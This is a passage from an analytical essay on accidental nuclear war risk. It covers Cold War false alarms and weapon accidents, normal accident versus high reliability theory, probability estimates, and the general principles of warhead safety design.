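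In another of Sagan's cases from the same crisis, the Air Force went ahead with a previously planned and approved test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific. Nothing malfunctioned. Arms Control Wonk (2010) points out that Moscow fortunately had no early warning satellites in 1962, because they might have reported an American missile launch during the crisis. Better sensors remove some dangers, but they also show each side more of the other's activity, which it could misread.

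### The bomber over Thule

Sagan devoted a chapter to redundancy, the engineering practice of having more than one way to do the same job. His main example was the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968.

Thule had one of the radars that would detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If the radar went silent, officers in the United States would not know whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept an armed bomber circling nearby so its crew could look at the base and report.

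The arrangement proved useful on 24 November 1961, when SAC lost contact with Thule and NORAD's headquarters in Colorado at the same time. Losing both at once looked like an attack, so SAC ordered its entire alert force to prepare for take-off. The bomber crew then reached Thule by radio and found the base unharmed. A single telephone switch in Colorado had carried all the lines. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, AT&T had wrongly assured the government that it had provided separate circuits.

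Just over six years later, the bomber on this patrol caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. Their conventional explosives went off and spread plutonium over the ice, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan asked what officers in the United States would have seen if the bomber had hit the radar station or if one of its bombs had produced a nuclear blast. They would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they expected to in a Soviet attack. The backup patrol could therefore have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent. The United States stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert the day after the crash.

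The two events show that counting backups is a poor way to judge safety, because a planner can draw two systems as independent without knowing what connects them. The same patrol cleared up one false alarm and might have caused a worse one. Its value depended on the bomber and the radar not failing for the same reason, but SAC had put them in the same place. The AT&T circuits were a different problem because people trusted a backup that did not exist. Neither event shows that SAC would have been safer with no backup at all.

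### The NORAD chip, mark by mark

The false alarms of June 1980, which Perrow described briefly, are much better documented now and can be compared with each item on his two lists.

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. The Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that these messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to 2s. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) adds that the messages had none of the standard codes for detecting such errors.

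At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two missiles launched from submarines, and seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. Within two minutes of the first display, SAC ordered its crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Borning puts the number of bomber crews at about 100. SAC's screen then cleared, before showing 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's own screen showed 200 submarine missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles listed as having already landed.

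Officers had three levels of emergency telephone conference. A missile display conference let the duty officers compare their data, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. The Pentagon's duty officer called the first and then the second. By then every command post believed the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain the second conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling it also triggered other procedures, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

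| Perrow's mark | Present in June 1980? |
|---|---|
| **Complexity** | |
| Proximity | No sign of it |
| Common-mode connections | Yes: one device wrote the messages to all the other command posts |
| Interconnected subsystems | Yes: a communications fault set bomber crews in motion |
| Limited substitutions | No: NORAD had a spare computer with different hardware and software |
| Feedback loops | Partly: NORAD reran the faulty set-up to find the error and caused another alert on 6 June |
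| Multiple, interacting controls | Yes: SAC's alert procedure ran alongside the conferences, which had effects of their own |
| Indirect information | Yes: NORAD's screen got its data by another route and never showed the false numbers |
| Limited understanding | Yes: engineers could not get the suspect chip to fail again in tests |
| **Tight coupling** | |
| No delays | Yes: SAC acted within two minutes, because its bombers would have had little time to escape |
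| Invariant sequences | Yes: the aircraft in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat |
| One method | No: officers could compare NORAD's messages with the sensors |
| Little slack | Partly: there was a spare computer but very little spare time |
| Designed-in buffers | Yes: the direct links from the sensors |
| Designed-in substitutions | Yes: the spare computer |

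The alarm was stopped because officers at SAC and the Pentagon could see that the sensors had detected nothing. Satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, as well as through NORAD's computers. The missile counts on their displays also changed without any pattern and differed from one post to another. This was partly luck, because a fault that sent every post the same believable attack would have been harder to dismiss.

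The incident meets most of Perrow's description of a system accident. A bad chip mattered only because of the message format, the missing error check, NORAD's inability to see its own output and SAC's instruction to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The exception is that the officers knew within minutes that no attack was under way, even though they didn't know why their screens showed missiles. Perrow's description therefore explains how the false warning arose and spread far better than how it ended.

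The false alarms of June 1980 also fit the theory's account of slow diagnosis. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, to President Carter, describes an earlier false display on 28 May that lasted six seconds. NORAD began to investigate but had not found the fault by 3 June. It then added a software check, which did not catch the error on 6 June. The memo attributes every false display to random 2s appearing in place of zeros, but it also lists displays of 9,000 missiles and 6 missiles, which that fault could not produce.

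NORAD eventually changed the test messages to no longer resemble warnings, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officers received new instructions to compare NORAD's data, under most conditions, with the direct feeds before alerting the bombers. These were sensible repairs, all made after the incident had exposed the faults.

### Other close calls

Seven months before the chip failed, on 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had got into the live warning display and that NORAD could not reproduce how it happened. The cause is therefore less clear than the common account, in which someone loaded a training tape by mistake. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were coming, and then that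 2,200 were. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learnt that other warning systems had detected nothing.

Brown's explanation reached Carter through the White House staff, in papers collected as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). He wrote that officers had noticed anomalies within a minute and had judged the threat false in less than six. This is hard to reconcile with a later National Security Archive briefing, which reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". Brown also assured Carter that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had eliminated the chance of a recurrence. He was strictly right, since the next false alarm had a different cause. But after June 1980 he told the president that his confidence in the computers had weakened further and that the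 situation was "very serious". As normal accident theory would predict, the lessons from the first failure had not helped him find the next one in advance.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when sunlight reflecting off clouds caused a new warning satellite to report five American missiles. Procedure required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He instead told his superiors that it was a false alarm before he could know that, partly because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. His departure from procedure stopped the error at the first human step. If he had reported an attack, others would still have had to believe him and order a launch.

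In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Russian satellites detected no other missiles, and the alarm ended. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced its launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the right people. This is the only known case in which a false warning reached a head of state who then had to decide whether to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

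Accidents with the weapons themselves were more violent. In January 1961 a bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, five of the six safety devices on one bomb failed, and Borrie credits a single low-voltage switch with preventing an explosion. A bomb torn from a disintegrating aircraft falls much like one dropped on purpose, so one event can defeat several safety devices at once. In September 1980 a technician near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a tool into the silo of a Titan II missile. The tool pierced the missile, fuel leaked and the missile exploded, though its warhead did not detonate.

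The Damascus accident looks more like Perrow's component failure accident, since engineers understand how a rocket fuel leak leads to an explosion. But it supports Sagan's point that safety competes with other aims. Borrie reports that the United States kept the ageing Titans in service longer than was safe because they were useful bargaining chips in arms control talks.

Borrie also reproduces a list of 13 incidents of near nuclear use that Chatham House, a London research institute, published in 2014. Only four began with false information in a warning system: the American alarms of 1979 and 1980, Petrov's satellite alarm and the Norwegian rocket. The other nine include four episodes from 1962, the 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the Kargil War and a later military standoff between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. These nine are evidence that nuclear weapons are dangerous, but Perrow's theory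 explains few of them, because leaders can move towards war through fear and misjudgement even when all the equipment works.

### How often the alarms went off

There were many more routine cases than famous ones. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences held over a year and a half.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences about possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
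| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) report in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* that there were between 43 and 255 conferences about possible threats each year from 1977 to 1983. Each year, either none or two of them reached the second level.

Apart from the November 1979 and June 1980 alarms, the threat assessment conferences were responses to real objects. In October 1979 a falling rocket body registered on a radar in Oregon as a submarine-launched missile. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts how William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wondered what to do with the "four or five minutes" he thought were left. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in an exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading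 for the United States.

NORAD told the senators that its computers or communications also sent out false information two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of these events before June 1980, which made them harder to learn from. The lack of records fits the prediction of poor reporting better than that of careful learning by trial and error.

### Safeguards or luck?

Hart and Goldwater denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June 1980. They thought the safeguards had worked, since people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. They considered starting the bombers' engines a prudent precaution, and thought many more decisions would have had to follow before an attack. Borning, a computer scientist who otherwise criticized the system, agreed that the country had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles.

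Congress's auditors at GAO were less comfortable. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and GAO testified four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be right, because the officers were in little danger of launching missiles, but Soviet forces might have seen the American preparations and begun preparing too. For this reason, Borning argued that the two countries' forces formed a single tightly coupled system. Pentagon officials saw no Soviet response in June 1980 but would not promise that there would be none the next time.

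Sagan's case for luck relies on events that could easily have coincided. If the Soviets had tested a missile during the false alarm, for example, officers would have seen a real launch as well as the false ones. As a rough check, if the 69 possible threats in early 1980 came at random over six months and each took a few minutes to resolve, the chance that one would overlap with a particular half-hour alert was about 1 in 100. The coincidence was therefore unlikely on any one night but plausible over decades. It would still have taken a chain of further mistakes to produce a war.

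Political tension is the more serious worry, because it can weaken many safeguards at once. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight during the Cold War to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions, and needed only two of the three to conclude with high confidence that an attack was under way. In a crisis the intelligence would already point to an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to trigger that conclusion. NORAD might even have treated the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. Officers dismissed the 1980 alarms because their sensors detected no attack and nobody expected a war, but they might have reasoned differently during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

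The peacetime record is therefore some evidence for the safeguards. People repeatedly caught false warnings, often quickly, and usually because designers had given them an independent source of information. It would be unfair to call all of that luck. But almost none of the evidence comes from the conditions in which an accidental war is most likely, and the little that does, from Moorestown, is not reassuring.

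### What the record allows

If the chance of an accidental nuclear war has been the same every year since 1960, at *p*, the probability of having had no such war in 66 years is (1 − *p*)<sup>66</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 4.4 per cent, so the absence of a war rules out a constant yearly risk above that at the 95 per cent confidence level. It does not distinguish a risk of 3 per cent from one in a million. Ruling out a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without such a war.

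This arithmetic supports Sagan's conclusion, which Borrie presented in Vienna, that the burden of proof lies with those who call the weapons safe. They cannot prove safety by counting years of peace or by citing what Sagan called "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Counting years cannot prove that disaster is likely either, so deciding who bears the burden is a judgement about how much is at stake.

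Near misses provide more data than wars do. Barrett and colleagues used them to estimate the risk that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a false alarm. Their model multiplies the rate of serious false alarms by the chance that officers pass one up to the national leader, and by the chance that the leader then launches. They calculate this separately for calm periods and for crises. They assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days and that the chance of one beginning in a given year is between zero and 6 per cent, most likely 2 per cent. Because the inputs are so uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times with values drawn from ranges.

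The median estimate was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

The model's weakest input is the probability that a leader would decide to launch. The model starts by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. For calm periods, the only case is Yeltsin's decision not to launch in 1995, which lowers the average to one third. For crises there were no cases, so the average stays at one half. Many people would expect a president to be far more reluctant than one third implies in peacetime. If the true probability in calm periods were 1 in 30, the calm-period part of the estimated average risk would shrink tenfold.

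Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, based his estimate on crises instead. His course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, identifies three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have led to a crisis over Cuba. One of them did, which gives a rate of one crisis in 50 years, or 2 per cent a year. He then estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2 to 1 per cent chance of nuclear use each year. This doesn't account for whether the first use would lead to full-scale war.

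The range of 10 to 50 per cent is a judgement about 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1 per cent. Hellman discounted the low figure because Kennedy's advisers didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a good reason to distrust Bundy's number, though it doesn't make Kennedy's accurate. With Bundy's figure, the result would be 0.02 per cent a year.

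| Basis | What it counts | Chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| No war since 1960 | Accidental nuclear war, at constant risk | Anything up to about 4 per cent |
| Barrett and colleagues, all periods | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Median 0.9 per cent; 90 per cent range 0.02 to 7 |
| Barrett and colleagues, crises only | The same, if leaders ignore false alarms in calm times | Median 0.3 per cent; 90 per cent range 0.001 to 5 |
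| Hellman's first three steps | Any use of nuclear weapons arising from a crisis over Cuba | 0.2 to 1 per cent |

The estimates overlap, but they don't independently confirm each other, because they count different things and Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's work. Both also depend on the assumption that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would be extremely dangerous. Dividing the model's mean risk from crises by its average crisis rate implies that roughly a third of such crises would end in a mistaken launch.

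The top of the model's range is also hard to reconcile with the absence of accidental war since 1960. At a constant 7 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would be less than 1 per cent. At the median of 0.9 per cent, it would be about 55 per cent, so the lower figures fit the record much better. The model uses false alarm rates from 1977 to 1983, and today's rates may differ.

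The model is more useful for comparing remedies, because the same doubtful inputs affect both sides of the comparison. Barrett and colleagues asked what would happen if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, in a way that each could verify. There would be just as many false alarms, but officers would have more time to recognise them as false. In the model, the median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year.

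## Evidence from organisations that run dangerous technology

Whereas Sagan looked for failures, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, had begun in the mid-1980s to study organisations that seemed bound to have disasters but had not. They watched these organisations work, and high reliability theory grew out of what they saw.

### The Berkeley field studies

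The group first studied the US air traffic control system, the electricity grid of the Californian company Pacific Gas and Electric, and flight operations on the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. It later added the company's Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from very different organisations felt they faced the same challenges.

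The carriers worked under the most extreme conditions. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe following the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains in total, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a third ship. They say only that their time aboard was "considerable", and they spent it mostly watching and talking to people. Formal interviews and questionnaires were little use early on, because researchers need to know roughly how a place works before they can write the questions.

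One officer likened an aircraft carrier to San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side, aircraft taking off and landing at the same time, and live bombs lying about. Many of the crew are about 20 years old. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months.

The most persuasive numbers are for the arresting gear, the cables that catch an aircraft as it lands. Crews set four engines by hand for the weight of each incoming aircraft. A setting that is too heavy can tear off the tailhook, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen in for mistakes. By April 1987 the Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which took about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members estimated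 that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. The researchers put the error rate at about one in a million.

A million settings without losing an aircraft is strong evidence that the risk per setting was low. If each setting had independently carried more than about a three-in-a-million chance of a loss, the chance of no losses would have been below 5 per cent. Nobody has comparable data on nuclear war. But crews did not record errors they corrected in time, so the record of a million settings measures how well the checks work together, not how often the first person gets the setting wrong.

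### Practices on the flight deck

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, which its crew follows for much of the day. When flying is busy or something goes wrong, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck must stop flight operations if they see a serious danger, without asking a superior first. Officers may later criticise the sailor's judgement, but they do not punish mistakes and often praise good decisions in public.

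Aircraft carrier crews appear to combine central control with local freedom by switching between them, which Perrow claimed no organisation could do. They are the best counterexample in the field studies, but they may have an advantage that Perrow's hardest cases lack, because a system has some slack if a sailor can halt everything and wait.

Training never stops, and nearly everyone aboard is teaching one job while learning another. The written manuals mostly record past errors, so people can learn from them what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship run well. Long-serving petty officers carry much of that knowledge from ship to ship. Rochlin and colleagues credit the high turnover with improving safety, because newcomers question routines and keep the crew from becoming complacent, but this is a guess, since they had no carrier with a stable crew for comparison. They also observed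 a ship whose preparation the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. Its crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

Crews also backed one another up. Roberts reports that the carriers had twenty kinds of communication device and that one sailor would watch another do a critical task. Because space was short, most backups were people with other jobs who knew enough to step in. Crews were cautious about new technology too. Radar operators logged data in grease pencil, and crews usually changed a proven method only after some unit had demonstrated a better one at sea.

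Showing that these practices cause the safety is harder. Roberts acknowledges that most research of this kind selects organisations because the researchers already think they are reliable, or should be. Badly run organisations might also train constantly and double-check everything, and researchers who study only successes would not discover this. She illustrates a related problem with an old army story about an inspector who noticed that one member of a gun crew always stood aside with an outstretched arm and a clenched fist. Nobody could explain why until a veteran recognised the drill for holding the horses, which the army had long since stopped using. Some of the practices the Berkeley group saw on the carriers may have been equally useless.

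### The 1994 exchange

Sagan's book presented the two theories as rivals, and in 1994 Perrow, La Porte and Sagan debated this in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. According to Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (2011), La Porte denied that the theories competed and regarded his group's research as a continuation of Perrow's. Perrow did not accept it as one, and he suspected the Berkeley researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied to judge them.

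The suspicion was reasonable, because Rochlin and colleagues published their carrier study in the Navy's own journal, thanked the Navy as a "gracious host", and warned against cutting its time at sea. But accident researchers are biased too. Perrow and Sagan worked largely from documents written after something went wrong, which rarely describe the thousands of days when someone noticed a problem in time. Bourrier did fieldwork at four nuclear power plants and found that workers often departed from the formal rules at some and seldom at others, a difference that an accident report on one plant would not have revealed.

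The theories can both be right, since some organisations may run hazardous systems for decades with very few serious accidents and still have a catastrophe eventually. They conflict if one side says that good organisation can remove practically all the risk, or the other says that it makes little difference. Rochlin never liked the name "high reliability", which suggested an absolute standard, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better.

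In practice, the two camps can reverse positions. Tamuz and Harrison (2006) applied both theories to five safety practices in hospitals. They used high reliability theory to highlight the danger that double-checking medicines can make staff less alert to risk. In his comparison of the theories, Sagan attributes that kind of warning about backups to Perrow's side.

A more damaging objection to the Berkeley group's work is that the organisations it chose may not have been complex and tightly coupled. The group itself reported that air traffic controllers follow fixed rules, such as keeping aircraft five miles apart, that leave a large safety margin. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, who criticise both theories from an engineer's standpoint, argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that designers deliberately made air traffic control loosely coupled, and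 that aircraft carriers in peacetime can usually delay or divert an aircraft. Perrow had said much the same about air traffic control. On this view, neither case refutes him, and air traffic control shows one of his own remedies, looser coupling, working. Diablo Canyon is a better test, because a nuclear plant is Perrow's standard example of a complex and tightly coupled system. But he never said that such plants would melt down often, so one plant's good record is consistent with both his theory and La Porte's.

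It is hard to say what evidence would refute either theory. If a reliable organisation has a disaster, its admirers can decide that it had stopped being reliable. Perrow's followers can explain a dangerous system's lack of disasters by saying that it has not run long enough, or that it was less complex than it looked. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow wrote of his own chart that "there is no way to avoid this possible circularity", and suggested testing the scheme on new systems with more rigorous concepts.

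The researchers disagreed even about which accidents fit Perrow's theory. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that Bhopal and Chernobyl met his criteria, but Perrow later said neither was a system accident. Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, tried to connect the two theories, but the dispute continued. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, found the core arguments "remarkably stable" and reported continuing complaints that the main concepts lacked precise definitions.

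### Tests by comparison

The obvious way to test normal accident theory is to measure the complexity and coupling of many similar plants and see whether those that score higher have more accidents. Hardly anyone has done this. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) noted that researchers had carried out very few tests since Perrow's book appeared, and described one for refineries.

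Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, examined 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997. He compared the number of accidental releases of hazardous substances with the resources available to each plant. He treated resources as a factor in coupling because a plant short of money and staff has less slack. Releases and resources were related at a significance level of 0.01, which means that if resources made no difference, a relationship at least that strong would appear in only about one sample in a hundred. Wolf also named interactive complexity as a predictor of reliability.

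Refineries suit this kind of test because there are many of them, they do similar work and they have accidents often enough to count. But a complex refinery is likely to be large, with more valves and pipes that can leak, so it might have more releases even if its failures never interacted. Most releases are also far less serious than a catastrophe. The study is therefore better evidence that coupling affects everyday safety than that it makes disaster inevitable.

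Wolf's own interpretation also partly supports Perrow's opponents. He concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budgets as well as from the chemistry of the process. If so, managers could loosen the coupling by spending more, and some of what Perrow attributed to a technology's structure depends on how managers choose to run it.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (1999) argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its vague concepts leave its scope unclear, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. He thought it offered little to policymakers. He also objected to recent attempts to expand it with ideas about power and group interests, as Sagan and then Perrow had done, because he thought these replaced it with a different theory.

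Perrow's own figures support the first complaint, since he classed as system accidents at most about 1 per cent of the events that nuclear plants reported. Rare accidents could still matter most if they were the ones that defeated every safeguard. This reply is weak for industry, because Perrow thought that mismanagement explained most of the famous disasters after 1984. It is stronger for nuclear warning, where some of the incidents that matter were system accidents. The false alarms at Moorestown in 1962 and at NORAD in June 1980 came from small failures that combined in ways nobody had foreseen.

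Hopkins's objection to the expanded theory is harder to answer, because a government could accept all of Sagan's findings and conclude that it needed more honest reporting rather than fewer weapons.

### Risky technologies without catastrophes

The Berkeley group studied single organisations. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) similarly asked why risky civilian technologies had produced no catastrophe in the United States as a whole. They looked at toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA research, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. Perrow had put nuclear power and recombinant DNA in his highest rank for catastrophic potential.

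Morone and Woodhouse had expected to find that regulators had botched the job, and were surprised by how sensible the methods were. Regulators tried to prevent accidents and to limit the damage from those they could not prevent. They sometimes assumed the worst when they did not know how bad a hazard was, although Morone and Woodhouse thought they should have done so more often. They tested for dangers before experience revealed them, and tried to decide which hazards deserved attention first. Even the accident at Three Mile Island exposed people within 50 miles to, on average, less than 1 per cent of a year's natural background radiation.

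Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged other explanations. The country might have been lucky, or the harm might not have appeared yet, as with cancers that take decades to develop. They also said ordinary trial and error is a poor way to manage such technologies because an error may affect millions of people, be impossible to reverse, or stay hidden for years. Evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate.

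Morone and Woodhouse's research gives reason to doubt that only luck can explain a good safety record. It is weaker evidence that the regulators were right, because Morone and Woodhouse started from a good outcome and worked backwards, as the Berkeley group did. They also studied hazards that officials could often test on a small scale. Scientists had carried out thousands of recombinant DNA experiments without any known harm to health, and Morone and Woodhouse thought this put the burden of proof on the critics. Sagan put the burden on the defenders of nuclear weapons. The difference seems justifiable, because nobody can test how nuclear crises end by running thousands of small ones.

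### Learning without practice

These findings apply to some tasks in nuclear command better than others. Crews who move and maintain warheads repeat physical work with real equipment, much as carrier crews do, so the field studies are fairly good evidence that training and discipline can prevent accidental detonations.

Warning crews also get frequent practice with quick feedback. In 1979 officers held routine conferences several times a day, and they would know within about half an hour of any launch whether it had been an attack. But very few events went beyond a routine conference, so practice becomes rarer as the decisions become more serious. A carrier's crew may set the arresting gear up to a thousand times on a busy day, whereas no American president is known to have had to decide whether to retaliate against a reported nuclear attack.

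One of Roberts's defining features of a high reliability organisation is that it is reluctant to learn its main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". This describes nuclear command very well but aircraft carriers less well, because the Navy can lose an aircraft and its crew and still learn from the accident. Its manuals are full of such lessons. When the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large carrier, Rochlin and colleagues predicted that its navy would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and would probably lose lives along the way. The best evidence for high reliability theory therefore comes from an organisation that became safe partly by having accidents, and nuclear command cannot learn from a nuclear exchange in that way.

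Organisations that run dangerous technology can learn from near misses, as civil aviation does. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a controller's message and a confusing map. Perrow reports that United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the hazard through an internal reporting scheme, which TWA did not have. Since 1975, a national system has collected reports of near accidents, more than 4,000 a year when Perrow wrote. An earlier scheme under the aviation regulator had failed because pilots and controllers would not support it. NASA ran the new one, which gave them immunity in all but extreme cases. NORAD, by contrast, kept no records before June 1980 of the false data that its computers sent out. Nuclear forces could copy the aviation system without waiting for a disaster. Doing so would probably improve their equipment and procedures,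 but it would reveal much less about how a president would behave with ten minutes to decide.

A deckhand's freedom to halt flying is harder to copy in nuclear warning crews. A deckhand who uses it by mistake delays some landings, but an officer who wrongly blocks a warning could cause the country to lose its land-based missiles. Crews have reportedly lost their posts for assessing false alarms too slowly, so officers know how their superiors view delay. A government that wanted to give warning crews the same freedom would first have to make delay less dangerous, most simply by giving up launch on warning. High reliability practices would then depend on one of the milder changes that Perrow recommended.

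The carrier studies also describe peacetime. Rochlin and colleagues accept that a navy takes more risks in war, and describe it as a "can-do" organisation that is slow to admit it is not ready. They thought an unusually difficult exercise might have contributed to the Enterprise running aground off San Diego. A nuclear crisis would put similar pressure on many organisations at once. Roberts regrets that her group studied only parts of larger organisations, and wants more research on how one organisation can contribute to another's failure. Nuclear command is an example, as NORAD's effect on SAC in June 1980 showed.

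That leaves simulation, which *High reliability organizations*, a summary of the theory on a social science blog, recommends. Nuclear command has to rely on simulation more than carriers do, because carrier crews can practise with the same deck and aircraft they would use in war. But realistic simulation is dangerous in a warning system because it can reach live screens, as it did at Moorestown in 1962 and at NORAD in 1979.

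## Engineering evidence on making nuclear systems safer

Training and culture can change how people run a dangerous machine, and engineers can also change its design. Perrow expected better design to help but never to be enough. Warheads are a good test of this claim because American engineers have worked on their safety since the 1950s and have published the principles they use, though not the detailed designs.

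### The sealed warhead

As a simple safeguard, crews carried the nuclear core of early American bombs separately and inserted it during the flight, shortly before they might use the bomb. If the aircraft crashed before then, the bomb's conventional explosive could go off but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In Perrow's terms, the weapon was loosely coupled, because someone had to complete a slow manual task before a nuclear explosion was possible.

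From the late 1950s, designers sealed the core inside the weapon. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reports that they did so because sealed weapons were easier to maintain, exposed workers to less radiation, were ready sooner and could go on missiles, where nobody could insert a core in flight. But with the core already inside, only switches and similar devices kept electricity away from the detonators. As Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, small motors turned many of these switches when they received 28 volts from the aircraft, and a short circuit in a crash could supply the same voltage. Other switches responded to acceleration or air pressure, and a fall from a broken aircraft could trigger them too, as at Goldsboro in 1961.

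Officials then had to decide how much risk to accept. An early Defense Department study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. In 1968 Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, set much stricter limits, which are essentially still in force.

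| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling | 1 in a billion over a warhead's lifetime |
| A crash, fire or other accident | 1 in a million each time a warhead is exposed |
| The conventional explosive goes off at one point | 1 in a million |

The last limit defines one-point safety. In a working weapon, the conventional explosive squeezes the plutonium evenly from all sides. A bullet or a crash would probably set the explosive off at a single point, which would push the plutonium out of shape and scatter it. A warhead is one-point safe if such an explosion has at most a one in a million chance of releasing nuclear energy equal to more than four pounds of TNT. This protection comes from the shape and arrangement of the materials, so it doesn't depend on a switch working.

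### Strong links and weak links

Around the time Walske set his limits, a safety group at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for fitting a weapon's parts together safely, found that it couldn't calculate whether existing weapons met them. There had been too few accidents to give useful statistics. The group began testing parts in fires and other harsh conditions, and the results shocked its engineers. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group showed visiting officials the damaged parts in a "burned board room".

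Sandia's answer, developed by 1972, was a design called enhanced nuclear detonation safety. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that could set off the explosive and keeps stray electricity out. Arming signals can enter only through two switches called strong links. Each lets signals through only after it receives one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, chosen because lightning and short circuits are extremely unlikely to produce it. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a person must enter one strong link's pattern, which the weapon doesn't store. The other strong link usually gets its pattern from sensors that recognise the weapon's intended flight path. A wrong pattern locks the switch in the safe position.

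A long enough fire would destroy the barrier and the strong links too. The designers therefore added a weak link, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode but that fails early in an accident, such as a capacitor that stops working at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the strong and weak links to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream melts long before the padlock softens, just as the weak link fails and disables the weapon before the strong links give way.

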